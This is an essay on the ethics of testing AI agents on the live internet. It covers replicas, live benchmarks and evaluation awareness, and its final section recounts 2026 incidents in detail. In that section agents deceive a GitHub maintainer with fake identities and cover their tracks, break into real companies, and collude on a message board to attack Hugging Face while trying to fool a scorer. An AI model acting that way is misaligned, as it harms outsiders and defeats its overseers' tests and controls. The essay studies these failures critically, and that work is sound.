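# The ethics of testing and deploying AI agents on the live internet

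## What counts as a live test, and who can be affected

The ethics of testing and deploying AI agents on the live internet concerns the risks that the agents' makers, testers and users impose on people who never chose to deal with them. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. The live internet is the public network of real websites, services and people. Companies and research bodies test and train agents there, and sell them for use there, often before anyone knows everything an agent can do.

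### What an AI agent is

Researchers do not agree on where ordinary software ends and an agent begins. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, treat the difference as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent the more complex its goals, the more open-ended its surroundings, the more it makes and revises its own plans, and the more directly it acts. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) needed a yes-or-no rule to choose 30 widely used products for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They required, among other things, that a system could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and could change things on a computer as well as read them. They also warn that verbs such as "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computation when people apply them to agents. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* (January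 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes agents as systems that can plan and take autonomous actions with an impact on real-world systems or environments.

All of these involve direct action, which is the part that matters most for ethics. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a chatbot, which interacts only with its user, with an agent, which also interacts with, for example, a flight booking website. Bad advice from a chatbot usually does harm only when somebody follows it, but a bad action by an agent may have taken effect before the user hears of it.

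### From an instruction to a change on a website

Suppose the secretary of an amateur choir asks an agent to book the small hall at the community centre for Thursday evening and let the members know.

The agent's model only generates text (or, in some systems, other media). Software around it, which developers call scaffolding, turns that text into actions. The scaffolding first sends the model the secretary's instruction, with a list of available tools and the format for using each. The model generates a command that names a tool, "open a page", and gives the address of the centre's website. The scaffolding runs the command in a real browser and feeds the contents of the page back to the model. That round trip is one tool call. Further calls open the booking calendar and look up Thursday, when another group already has the seven o'clock slot. The secretary did not say what to do in that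 case. The model generates a plan to take eight o'clock, fill in the form and press "confirm", which roughly fits her words.

Until the agent presses the button, the centre's server has only sent out pages. Then the server writes a new record to the centre's database, and a table-tennis club that wanted the hall at eight can no longer book it. The agent then emails forty choir members, and because one address on the list is out of date, a stranger learns where and when the choir meets. The secretary approved the errand, but nobody approved the individual steps.

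### Tests, training runs and products

An agent might be filling in that form for several reasons. In a capability test, someone measures what the agent can do, for example by giving it a hundred bookings to make and counting the successes. In a training run, the developer uses the results to change the model. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for desirable outputs, so sequences of steps that end in a completed booking become more likely. In a research deployment, the developer gives an unfinished agent to a limited group of users, partly to learn from what happens. In a commercial deployment, the agent is an ordinary product.

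A live test is an evaluation or training run in which an agent can reach the live internet, even if the tester mistakenly believes the test environment is closed. Deployment is the release of an agent to users who give it real tasks.

These categories overlap in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI development as a series of stages, from training to updates after release, and says that these stages often overlap. When Anthropic gave its browser agent to a pilot group in August 2025, it said that internal testing could not reproduce the way people really browse, and that it would use the pilot to improve its defences. The agent is now an ordinary product, but Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes training the model against a growing library of attacks, some of which the company found by monitoring real use. Cursor, which makes a coding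 tool, trains its Composer model on the work of real users and produces a new version every five hours. It says it does this because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Cursor's customers are therefore also a source of training data, and may use two different versions of the model in one day.

Not every developer works like this. *Position* (2026), which argues for continual learning, observes that systems trained by reinforcement learning typically stop learning once they are in use. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes a middle course, in which developers use data from one deployment to improve the next. But enough developers learn from use that what an activity is called is a poor guide to how much care it needs. The table-tennis club loses its slot whether the agent was under test, in training or on sale, and the club cannot find out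 which.

### Four levels of exposure

A better guide is what the agent can reach. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) sorts the standard tests of web agents into two groups, those that run in closed copies and those that run on the real web. For outsiders that division is too coarse, because it puts looking at a page together with changing one. Four levels capture more of what matters to them:

- At the lowest level the agent works in a replica, a closed copy or imitation of websites and services in which it can act without reaching real ones. WebArena, as *WebForge* (2026) describes it, is a set of four self-contained web applications with 812 tasks. The choir's agent would be booking a hall that does not exist.
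- At the next level the agent reads live pages. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark that spans 108 real websites, leaves out any task that needs real money, private account data or strong side effects such as a purchase or a sent email. The choir's agent could look up Thursday but would stop short of "confirm".
- Above that, the agent writes to live services: it books, buys, posts, edits and sends. Products at this level differ in how many brakes they have. Staufer and colleagues, whose data run to the end of 2025, report that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent needed the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout, while Perplexity's Comet browser carried on by itself once the user had started it.
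- At the highest level the agent has open access to the internet and the tester has switched off safeguards, in order to measure everything the model is capable of. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking skills in this way. Its reasoning is that a capable human attacker would have the internet too, and that a filter which blocks dangerous behaviour also hides whether the model could have carried it out. AISI's *Incident Report* sets out this policy while disclosing that some agents had taken unsanctioned actions, meaning actions outside what the tester authorised, against real people and organisations in July 2026.

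The levels rank access, and more access does not always mean more harm. An agent that only reads can still do damage by reading too much. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to somebody else's service and slows it down for everyone. An agent that makes one small booking with the hall's permission may do no harm.

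Testers can also easily grant a higher level of access than they intended. A browser that can open a page can usually submit the form on it, so a tester who wants an agent only to read has to block writing separately. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and did not foresee that they would use it to approach real people. Even a replica belongs at the bottom of the scale only while its containment works, that is, while technical limits keep the agent inside the test environment.

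### Three kinds of ignorance

People who say that nobody knows what an agent will do may be referring to any of three gaps in knowledge, and filling one would still leave the other two.

One gap is that the developer may never have checked whether the choir's agent is able to exploit a weakness in the booking site and move the other group's reservation when it finds seven o'clock taken. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that pre-release test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

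Knowing what an agent can do doesn't tell us how often it will do it. An agent that can move someone else's reservation might never do so, or might do so once in ten thousand errands. At the 2024 workshop behind Toner and colleagues' report, an agent asked to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. In earlier trials the same agent had once reserved the right book at the wrong branch, and once got both right. Agents have become far more reliable since, so the example is a poor guide to how often they fail now, but it shows that the same instruction to the same agent can change a library's records in three different ways. Repeated runs help estimate how often an agent will do something in real use, but less than one would hope, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as the *International AI Safety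 Report 2026* also finds, and may behave differently in each. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

The last gap lies outside the agent. Even a developer who knew exactly which buttons the choir's agent would press might not foresee how others would react. The centre's website might automatically suspend any account that books too quickly, and the suspension might cancel the choir's standing reservation for its Christmas concert. The centre might have its own agent answering enquiries, and the two might exchange messages all night. A volunteer who saw the traffic in the morning could reasonably mistake it for an attack and shut the site down for the weekend. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, argue that nobody can list all of an agent's possible actions in advance, and that agents strain assumptions that operators of online services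 have long relied on, such as clear intentions and identifiable actors. The reactions of those operators, their software and their customers are even harder to list.

Testers can learn a good deal about an agent's ability from a replica, and something about its conduct. But a replica includes only the responses from the outside world that its builders thought to imitate, so the volunteer's response would be missing unless they had thought of it.

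### Who gains and who bears the risk

A bystander is any person or organisation affected by an agent, other than its developer, tester or user. The community centre is therefore a bystander, but it operates a site, so it can write terms of use, block traffic and look at its own records. The table-tennis club has none of these powers, so it makes sense to list the centre separately.

| Party | In the choir example | May gain | May lose |
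|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that built the agent | Revenue, and knowledge of how the agent performs | Reputation, and perhaps damages |
| Tester | The developer's staff, or an outside body | Evidence of faults before they spread | May cause the harm it was looking for |
| User | The secretary | An hour of her evening | Money, private data, the choir's good name |
| Site operator | The community centre | A paying customer | Server capacity, accurate records, staff time |
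| Other bystanders | The table-tennis club; the stranger with the email | Safer agents later on, possibly | The slot, some time, some privacy |

The same organisation or person can fill several rows. Anthropic both builds and tests its agents, and the secretary is a bystander to every agent but her own. The difference between testing and deployment matters here, at least to the site operator. A deployed agent books the centre's hall for a real choir that will pay for it, but someone has to cancel the false booking a test agent makes.

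The centre's powers are also weaker than they look, because it often cannot tell that an agent is at work. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, 7 published stable technical identifiers that websites could use to recognise them. For 21, they found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI, and 6 presented themselves to websites as ordinary browsers. In the price-monitoring case, the operator of the overloaded service can see the surge in queries but not the account behind them.

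Economists use the term "externality" for a harm that a transaction imposes on people who are not party to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the term to agents and notes that the usual remedies are liability after the harm and regulation before it. Liability works only if somebody can trace the harm to an actor, which is difficult when a web page, a model, a user's permission and a missing check all contributed to the same bad order.

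### The ethical question

When a secretary agrees to let an agent act for her, she accepts the risk to her own money and data, but it is not obvious that her agreement covers anything else. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the consent of the person who delegates a task does not settle whether an action that affects someone else is legitimate. In the study's material, effects on third parties were clearly visible in 30 cases, but those parties rarely received notice or had any way to challenge what the agent did.

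The question can then be put precisely: who may expose whom to outcomes that nobody can yet list?

Each part of the question needs its own answer. The agent may be run by a company with a product to sell, a public institute looking for dangers, or a secretary with a hall to book, and a reason that is good enough for one of them may not be good enough for another. The people affected range from a site operator who could refuse, if they knew, to a stranger who has never heard of the agent. The outcomes can also be harder to predict than those of more familiar risks. A learner driver endangers people who did not agree to it, but the kinds of accident that learners have are well known, and insurers can estimate how often they happen. The community centre could likewise decide whether to put up with an occasional double booking, but it has much less to go on when the people running the agent cannot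 say what else might happen.

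## What the live internet shows that a copy cannot

A developer who cannot say what else an agent might do can find out by letting it use real websites and watching. The case for this is strong, because an agent that people are going to use will eventually encounter real websites anyway. If the developer has only run it in a replica, it will fill in its first real booking form on a customer's errand, while thousands of other errands are under way and perhaps nobody is watching any of them. A small live test lets the agent first use real websites while engineers are recording every step and can stop the run. The test may leave the community centre with one false booking but spare it, and many places like it, a long series of real mistakes later.

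How far this case holds depends on how much a good copy can already tell the developer.

### How a replica works

WebArena, the best-known replica for web agents, runs on the tester's own server. Its websites imitate a shop, the shop's back office, a discussion forum and a site for software projects. The agent works through a task in a browser, and a script then checks the result. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds 532 longer and more tedious tasks to the same websites and describes three kinds of check. The script can compare the agent's answer with the correct one, compare the address of the last page with the expected address, or read the page to see whether the right thing has changed. For the choir's errand, it would open the calendar and look for the choir's name on Thursday evening. The tester then restores the server to its original state, so the next agent starts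 with the same calendar.

In WebArena's early days, GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks and people completed 78.24%, according to figures quoted in *WebForge*. Models have improved a great deal since, but the more interesting recent progress is in the replica sites. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *WEBSERV* that each new copy of the WebArena shop took about nine seconds to start and 6.78 GiB of storage. Their system stores only the parts of the disk that a run changes, which cuts this to under two seconds and 28 MiB and lets one machine run more than 200 separate copies at once. They used these copies to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning. Its success rate rose from about a quarter of the tasks to 57.3%, ahead of the much larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 50.0%.

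An agent can learn a lot about using websites by training on copies, without visiting other people's sites. But Lu and colleagues also tested the model on copies, so their result does not show how well it would do on the live internet.

### What the copy leaves out

Most copies are tidier than the live web. *WebForge* argues that agents look more robust than they are on WebArena and similar replicas, which lack pop-ups, cookie notices and slow connections, among other things. *WAREX* (2025) points out that the usual tests also assume that websites never break down and that nobody tries to trick the agent. *WebCoach* (2025) uses live sites because real users have to deal with changing content, login pages and shifting layouts. On a replica, an agent would not have to cope with the centre's volunteer moving the booking calendar to another page overnight.

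A replica also has no people who can respond to what the agent does. The copy of the centre's booking site accepts any booking with the right fields filled in. The real site might send a code to the secretary's phone or block the agent as a bot, and someone at the centre might ring the next day to ask why the choir has changed its evening.

Replicas also lack other agents, and in the newer ones this is deliberate. Lu and colleagues give every agent its own copy because agents that share a server can interfere with one another and make training unstable. On the live internet, agents do share servers. If the agents of three choirs try to book the same slot at the same moment, the centre's website has to handle all their requests, and that situation can't arise when 200 agents each have a separate copy.

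A test of 812 tasks on a copy will usually miss a mistake that an agent makes once in ten thousand tasks, but so will a small live test. If the agent itself causes the mistake, testers can look for it better on the copy, where they can repeat a task a hundred thousand times without troubling anyone. But a mistake caused by an oddity of a real website, such as a calendar that skips an hour when the clocks change, will appear only on that website, unless someone has built the oddity into the copy.

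### Scores on copies and on real websites

Miyai and colleagues gave three models both their replica tasks and a smaller set of tasks on real websites.

| Model | Replica, 532 tasks | Real websites, 70 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% |

The two stronger models' success rates fell by about a third on real websites. GPT-5's 31.4% is 22 successes out of only 70 tasks, with a margin of error of roughly eleven percentage points either way. The drop is larger than the margin for both of the stronger models, but GPT-4o's apparent improvement is only about two tasks, which is too few to be meaningful. The two sets also contain different tasks, so some of the drop may come from harder tasks rather than from real websites.

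*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tests agents on 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, such as buying things, booking appointments and applying for jobs. For each task, a person first did the whole thing by hand and identified the one request to the server that would make it final. During the agent's run, software blocked that request and let all other traffic through. Under this setup, the choir's agent could have filled in the centre's real form and pressed "confirm" without the booking reaching the centre.

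Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the live tasks, the most of the eight models. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 74.7% on imitations of commercial websites, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL*, although those tasks are different. GPT-5.4 completed 6.5% of the live tasks, but it often gave up after a handful of steps, so its score is a poor measure of what it could have done.

Zhang and colleagues also read 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed runs, some of which had more than one fault. Anti-bot defences stopped the agent in eight of them, and it got stuck at a login or sign-up page in five. Those failures depend on the barriers that a real website puts up against outsiders. But a good replica could also have revealed the other faults: the agent stopped short of the final step in seven runs, chose the wrong version of a product in four and invented details for a form in two.

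Live websites are not always difficult for agents. WebForge cites a score of 30% for an early version of the Browser Use agent on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. By July 2026, a list kept by the vendor Steel.dev showed a newer version scoring 97.0%. Zhang and colleagues class the Online-Mind2Web tasks as read-only. *WebRetriever* (2026) also reports a gap between older benchmarks and realistic tasks, and found that agents did better when given a website's operating instructions, so some of the difficulty is probably unfamiliarity. On this evidence, the remaining difficulty is in changing things on other people's websites.

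The final request is also where outsiders are most exposed. TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard covers a second set of 130 live tasks. In May 2026, it showed that one model sent the right type of final request in 63 of them (48.46%), but an automated judge accepted the contents in only 24 (18.46%). If the requests had not been blocked, as many as 39 faulty orders, bookings or applications would have gone to real companies.

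### Agents that recognise a test

These scores mostly measure ability. Whether an agent that could do harm will refrain is harder to test in a copy, because the model may detect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The clues might include a calendar with no past bookings or an instruction that seems designed to tempt it. If the model then behaves better than it otherwise would, the test overstates how well it will behave at the real centre.

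When a model recognises some test runs as tests, the overall rate of unsanctioned actions can understate the rate in the runs it takes to be real, because the overall rate averages the two groups. If the model recognises 90% of the runs and never misbehaves in them, an overall rate of 1% means that it misbehaved in 10% of the remaining runs. Even the 10% figure predicts real use only if real use resembles the runs that the model failed to recognise.

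In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that a model mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in 2% of cases near the start of one experimental training run and in 20.6% near the end. These figures cover one run and one set of tests, and they leave out any case in which the model had the thought but did not write it down. They also do not show by themselves that the model acted differently as a result. Their paper from that month, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, reported causal evidence that models misbehaved covertly less often when they were aware of a test than when they were not.

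Measurements from 2026 mostly show newer models voicing evaluation awareness more often than older ones. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, says that Opus 4.8 did so more often than recent predecessors. A second measure gave the opposite result, which Anthropic believed to be wrong. According to the AI publication Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra voiced evaluation awareness much more than the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also puts less of its reasoning into words, so its true rate of awareness may be higher still. Apollo Research tested Astra before its release and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

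A model may behave better when it recognises a test, which makes one of OpenAI's own results difficult to interpret. After agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and that Astra never did. Astra may be much better behaved, but *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points to another possible explanation. It describes a different test, in which OpenAI placed a forbidden shortcut next to a hard hacking problem. Astra left the shortcut alone, but in at least half of the runs its reasoning considered how it would be graded. That does not prove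 that Astra would have taken the shortcut in a real job, and no test that Astra can recognise will show whether it would. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Testing on the live internet only partly keeps a model from recognizing a test. A real website removes the clues that come from a bad imitation, but the instruction may still read like a test question. A model that mistakes a real website for a test may also treat the people behind it as if they weren't real. One compromise is to build tests out of real work. The technology site Sify reports that OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks, in which Astra set off roughly half as many of the more serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tasks probably look less like traps,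 but simulated tasks still don't affect any strangers.

### The argument for releasing early

OpenAI has a general policy of learning from real use, which it calls iterative deployment. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) argued that releasing systems gradually would give people and institutions time to understand the technology and adapt to it while the stakes were relatively low. Two months later, *Our approach to AI safety* added that research and testing could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse a system. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) justifies the policy on the grounds that, if progress is a continuous series of steps, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

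The first premise, that real use reveals things laboratory tests miss, is well supported. None of the replicas described above would have shown how often real websites block agents. But the premise justifies only as much live exposure as is needed to learn those things, which may be a few hundred supervised tasks rather than a product launch.

Findings about one model may not apply to the next. Taken at face value, OpenAI's figures of 48% and zero mean that conduct changed enormously between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, so what the company had learned about Sol was a poor guide to Astra. Methods of observation can also go out of date. A developer that relies on reading a model's reasoning will see less if the next model writes less of it down.

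The premise that matters most to outsiders is that early harms are small and reversible. This was easier to accept in 2023, when the product was mainly a chatbot. Whether it holds for agents depends largely on the action. The community centre can cancel a mistaken booking, but nobody can take back the email that told the stranger where and when the choir meets. Zhang and colleagues built their experiment around the fact that the last step of an ordinary errand is often irreversible, and they left out tasks, such as certain payments, whose effects they could not contain by blocking a single request.

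Somebody has to undo even a reversible harm. The volunteer at the centre has to notice the booking, work out that it is false and tell the table-tennis club that the hall is free. Small harms also add up. An agent product that runs a million errands a day and gets one in a thousand wrong makes a thousand mistakes a day. Most are too minor for anyone to report, so the developer may never learn the total.

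The stakes are probably no longer low for the most capable agents. The unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations that AISI disclosed happened in tests, before anyone had released those agents to the public in that form. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes stricter isolation, monitoring of every complete run, and an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. These precautions are sensible, and hard to reconcile with the idea that early exposure does little harm. In the 2023 statement, OpenAI allowed that the balance of benefits and harms might shift, and said it would then change its plans for continuous deployment. The premise that the stakes are low still seems reasonable for a weak agent, or for a strong one with very narrow permissions.

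Iterative deployment also requires the developer to learn from what goes wrong quickly enough to affect the next release. The test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack is good evidence that it does learn. But Hugging Face never agreed to be involved, and the test is less useful if the next model can recognise it.

Finally, society has to adapt. Websites have already begun to, for example with the defences that stopped Claude Sonnet 4.6. These defences are blunt, because they shut out well-behaved agents along with bad ones and make human visitors prove that they are human. People without a website have fewer options. When agents do not identify themselves, the table-tennis club sees only that someone has taken its slot, so it cannot know that it needs to adapt to agents.

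### What live results are worth, and to whom

Some researchers object to live testing on scientific grounds, because its results are hard to repeat. WebForge reports that nearly half of the tasks in Mind2Web, an early collection based on real websites, were out of date within two years. Miyai and colleagues chose a replica for their main experiments because product lists and review counts change too often for answers to stay the same. *Emergence WebVoyager* notes that changing websites also make it hard to check automatically whether an agent has succeeded. The internet may also contain the answers to the test. Anthropic lowered two of Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of web research, by about a quarter of a percentage point each after finding more cases in which the model had reached an answer in an unintended way.

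Good records partly address this objection. Zhang and colleagues save video, screenshots, network traffic, the agent's messages and its browser actions, so others can check a run even after the website has changed. Replicas also have problems. *Web$hell* (2026) could not reproduce 23 of WebArena's 812 tasks because a set of Wikipedia pages was no longer available to download. According to Miyai and colleagues, about 20% of WebArena's tasks have ambiguous instructions or errors in their answers. In one task, an agent was told to buy the highest-rated product under $20 and bought something with a perfect rating. The script marked this as a failure, and would do so on every run, because the official answer was that the website could not sort by rating.

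The practical objection to using the live internet is stronger for training, because reinforcement learning needs many attempts from the same starting point. Feng, Bo and colleagues (2026) used both copies and live websites in *From Local Skills to Long-Horizon Web Tasks*, and say that live sites are generally a poor fit for methods that learn continuously from fresh attempts. Cursor's practice shows that a developer can use such methods live when real users supply the attempts.

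Replicas are also becoming more like the live internet. WebForge generates whole websites automatically and then adds pop-ups, cookie notices and delays. WAREX sits between an agent and an existing test and introduces faults, attacks and changes to the page. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trained agents in a simulated web and then tested them in a real browser, though still on artificial pages. Success rates rose by 20 to 27 percentage points depending on the skill, but by only 9 on the hardest tasks. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) trains a model to predict what each possible action would do to a page, so that an agent can compare the predicted results before acting, but the training data come from WebArena.

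Defenders of live testing can rightly answer that the builders of a replica have to learn from the real web what to put in it. WebForge's software, for example, searches real websites for designs and data. But this doesn't mean every tester needs the live web. Once one tester has found that the centre's calendar skips an hour in spring, the others can build the fault into a replica and leave the centre alone.

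Other developers can learn from a fault found in live testing only if the tester reports it. Zhang and colleagues published their tools and recordings, but a company that finds the same fault while improving a product has a commercial reason to keep it private. Live testing also affects third parties, even when the tester is careful. Apart from the blocked final requests, the ClawBench agents sent 177,687 requests of a kind that can change something on a server. More than half went to advertising and tracking companies, whose records now include the behavior of simulated shoppers. Zhang and colleagues checked the 464 requests that looked most like a purchase or submission and found that none had completed an irreversible task. But one agent opened an account on the scheduling site Doodle before the block took effect, and others visited websites outside their task, where the blocking software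 offers little protection because it is set to catch one particular request.

Developers can fairly reply that safer agents will benefit the centre too. The size of that benefit depends on whether developers share their findings. If six companies keep their results private, the centre may have to cancel six false bookings so that each company can learn the same thing.

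## How AI tests reached outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered that agents in their tests had attacked real organisations or real people. All of these tests were cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can break into computer systems. Testers want to learn how much damage a model could do in the wrong hands, so they usually switch off its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity. The agent in such a test is skilled, has instructions to attack something, and has fewer restraints than a released product. The safety of outsiders therefore depends on the barriers between the test and the rest of the internet.

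AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. Anthropic's agents had access because of a mistake in setting up the test. OpenAI tried to keep its agents off the internet, but they got past its containment.

### Access granted on purpose

AISI ran its test to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data on the network. Seven models made 122 runs in total. Each agent ran on a virtual machine isolated from AISI's other systems, but it could use the live internet, and the developers' classifiers were off.

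Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two, from a single run, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and propose changes to it. The agent researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer refused the code.

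The agent also sent messages and files to other people to persuade them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One member of the public was suspicious enough to open the code only in an isolated environment. In another case, an agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

AISI had not told the agents to limit their use of the internet or to refrain from deceiving people. It says it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, needed such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. AISI doesn't treat this as a full explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had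 all the instructions they needed.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. The people running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The alert came from general security monitoring, up to three days after the first unsanctioned action. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation itself.

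AISI can't yet say when the agents reasoned as if their actions affected the real world, or how far they treated those actions as part of a fictional exercise. It describes the evidence so far as mixed. Knowing this would help to predict what the models would do outside a test, but the maintainer had to deal with the malicious code either way.

AISI found no real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. It also says that several attempts nearly succeeded, and that they failed because outsiders who didn't know about the test were vigilant, not because a technical barrier stopped them.

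### Access left open by mistake

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude, the company's family of models, could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.

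All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They used environments from Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers before release. Anthropic told the agent in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither noticed. The classifiers and the usual monitoring were off, but the models had their safety training.

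In the most serious incident, a model got into a real company's systems because the company shared its name with a fictional one in the test. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers normally check that the company names they invent don't belong to a real business or website, but this time they missed a little-known domain. In four of Anthropic's runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company and found the real one instead. It took login details and got into a database containing several hundred rows of data from the company's live systems. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason in any of them. In two of the runs, it concluded that the real company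 must be part of the exercise.

In another incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry that programmers install code from. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that the agent had not been looking for. The agent obtained login details there and used them to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded, wrongly, that everything was simulated, partly because the systems it saw gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

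In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model could not reach its intended target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it concluded that the system was real and unrelated to the exercise, and it stopped without prompting.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is largely fair, because the company told its agents to attack something and falsely told them that nothing they could reach was real. This description fits the research model best. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued after recognising a real system, and Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

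Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says that its three incidents each involved a different one. Irregular focuses on the company with the matching name and says that the problem affected a few of its customers, whom it doesn't name. Several models targeted the same real domain, and one went to a website with a similar name and collected publicly posted login details. Irregular also says that the disclosures other companies made after 30 July concern the same underlying issue. Counting each company's announcement as a new incident will therefore give too high a total, although attacks by more than one model are still separate intrusions for the domain's owner.

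Irregular also argues that the episode provides little information about any particular model, because the domain lacked common protections and most leading models could have broken into it. This is a reasonable point about the models' skill, but it doesn't settle whether a model should have tried to break in.

The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents happened in April, and evidence of it had been in the company's records for about three months when Anthropic started its review on 23 July. The company stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything themselves.

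### Containment that failed

OpenAI's test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a specified software weakness into a working attack. The agents had no direct internet connection, and each was supposed to work alone. Some ran GPT-5.6 Sol, and others ran an unreleased research model of similar scale that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. In July the agents started to communicate with one another, got past the limits on their internet access and broke into Hugging Face.

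*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best figures on the agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt work at METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations that OpenAI invited to investigate. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them found an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% quickly took part.

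Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Explanations of the agents' aim have changed. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that they had been looking for the solutions to the test. Hugging Face reached the same conclusion in its technical account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, think the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents could already produce the correct answers. But they had read that the scorer would also check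 how they had obtained those answers, and they were looking for a way to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. OpenAI notes that the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

Nobody had told these agents that Hugging Face was imaginary. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on a real company's system. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board, and the first treated this as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

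According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They obtained login details for several of Hugging Face's internal services, read a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into public datasets. Before reaching Hugging Face, they took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service. In its 28 July update, OpenAI reported that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, with login details already exposed online. They only read from two of these accounts and used the other two to store data or relay traffic.

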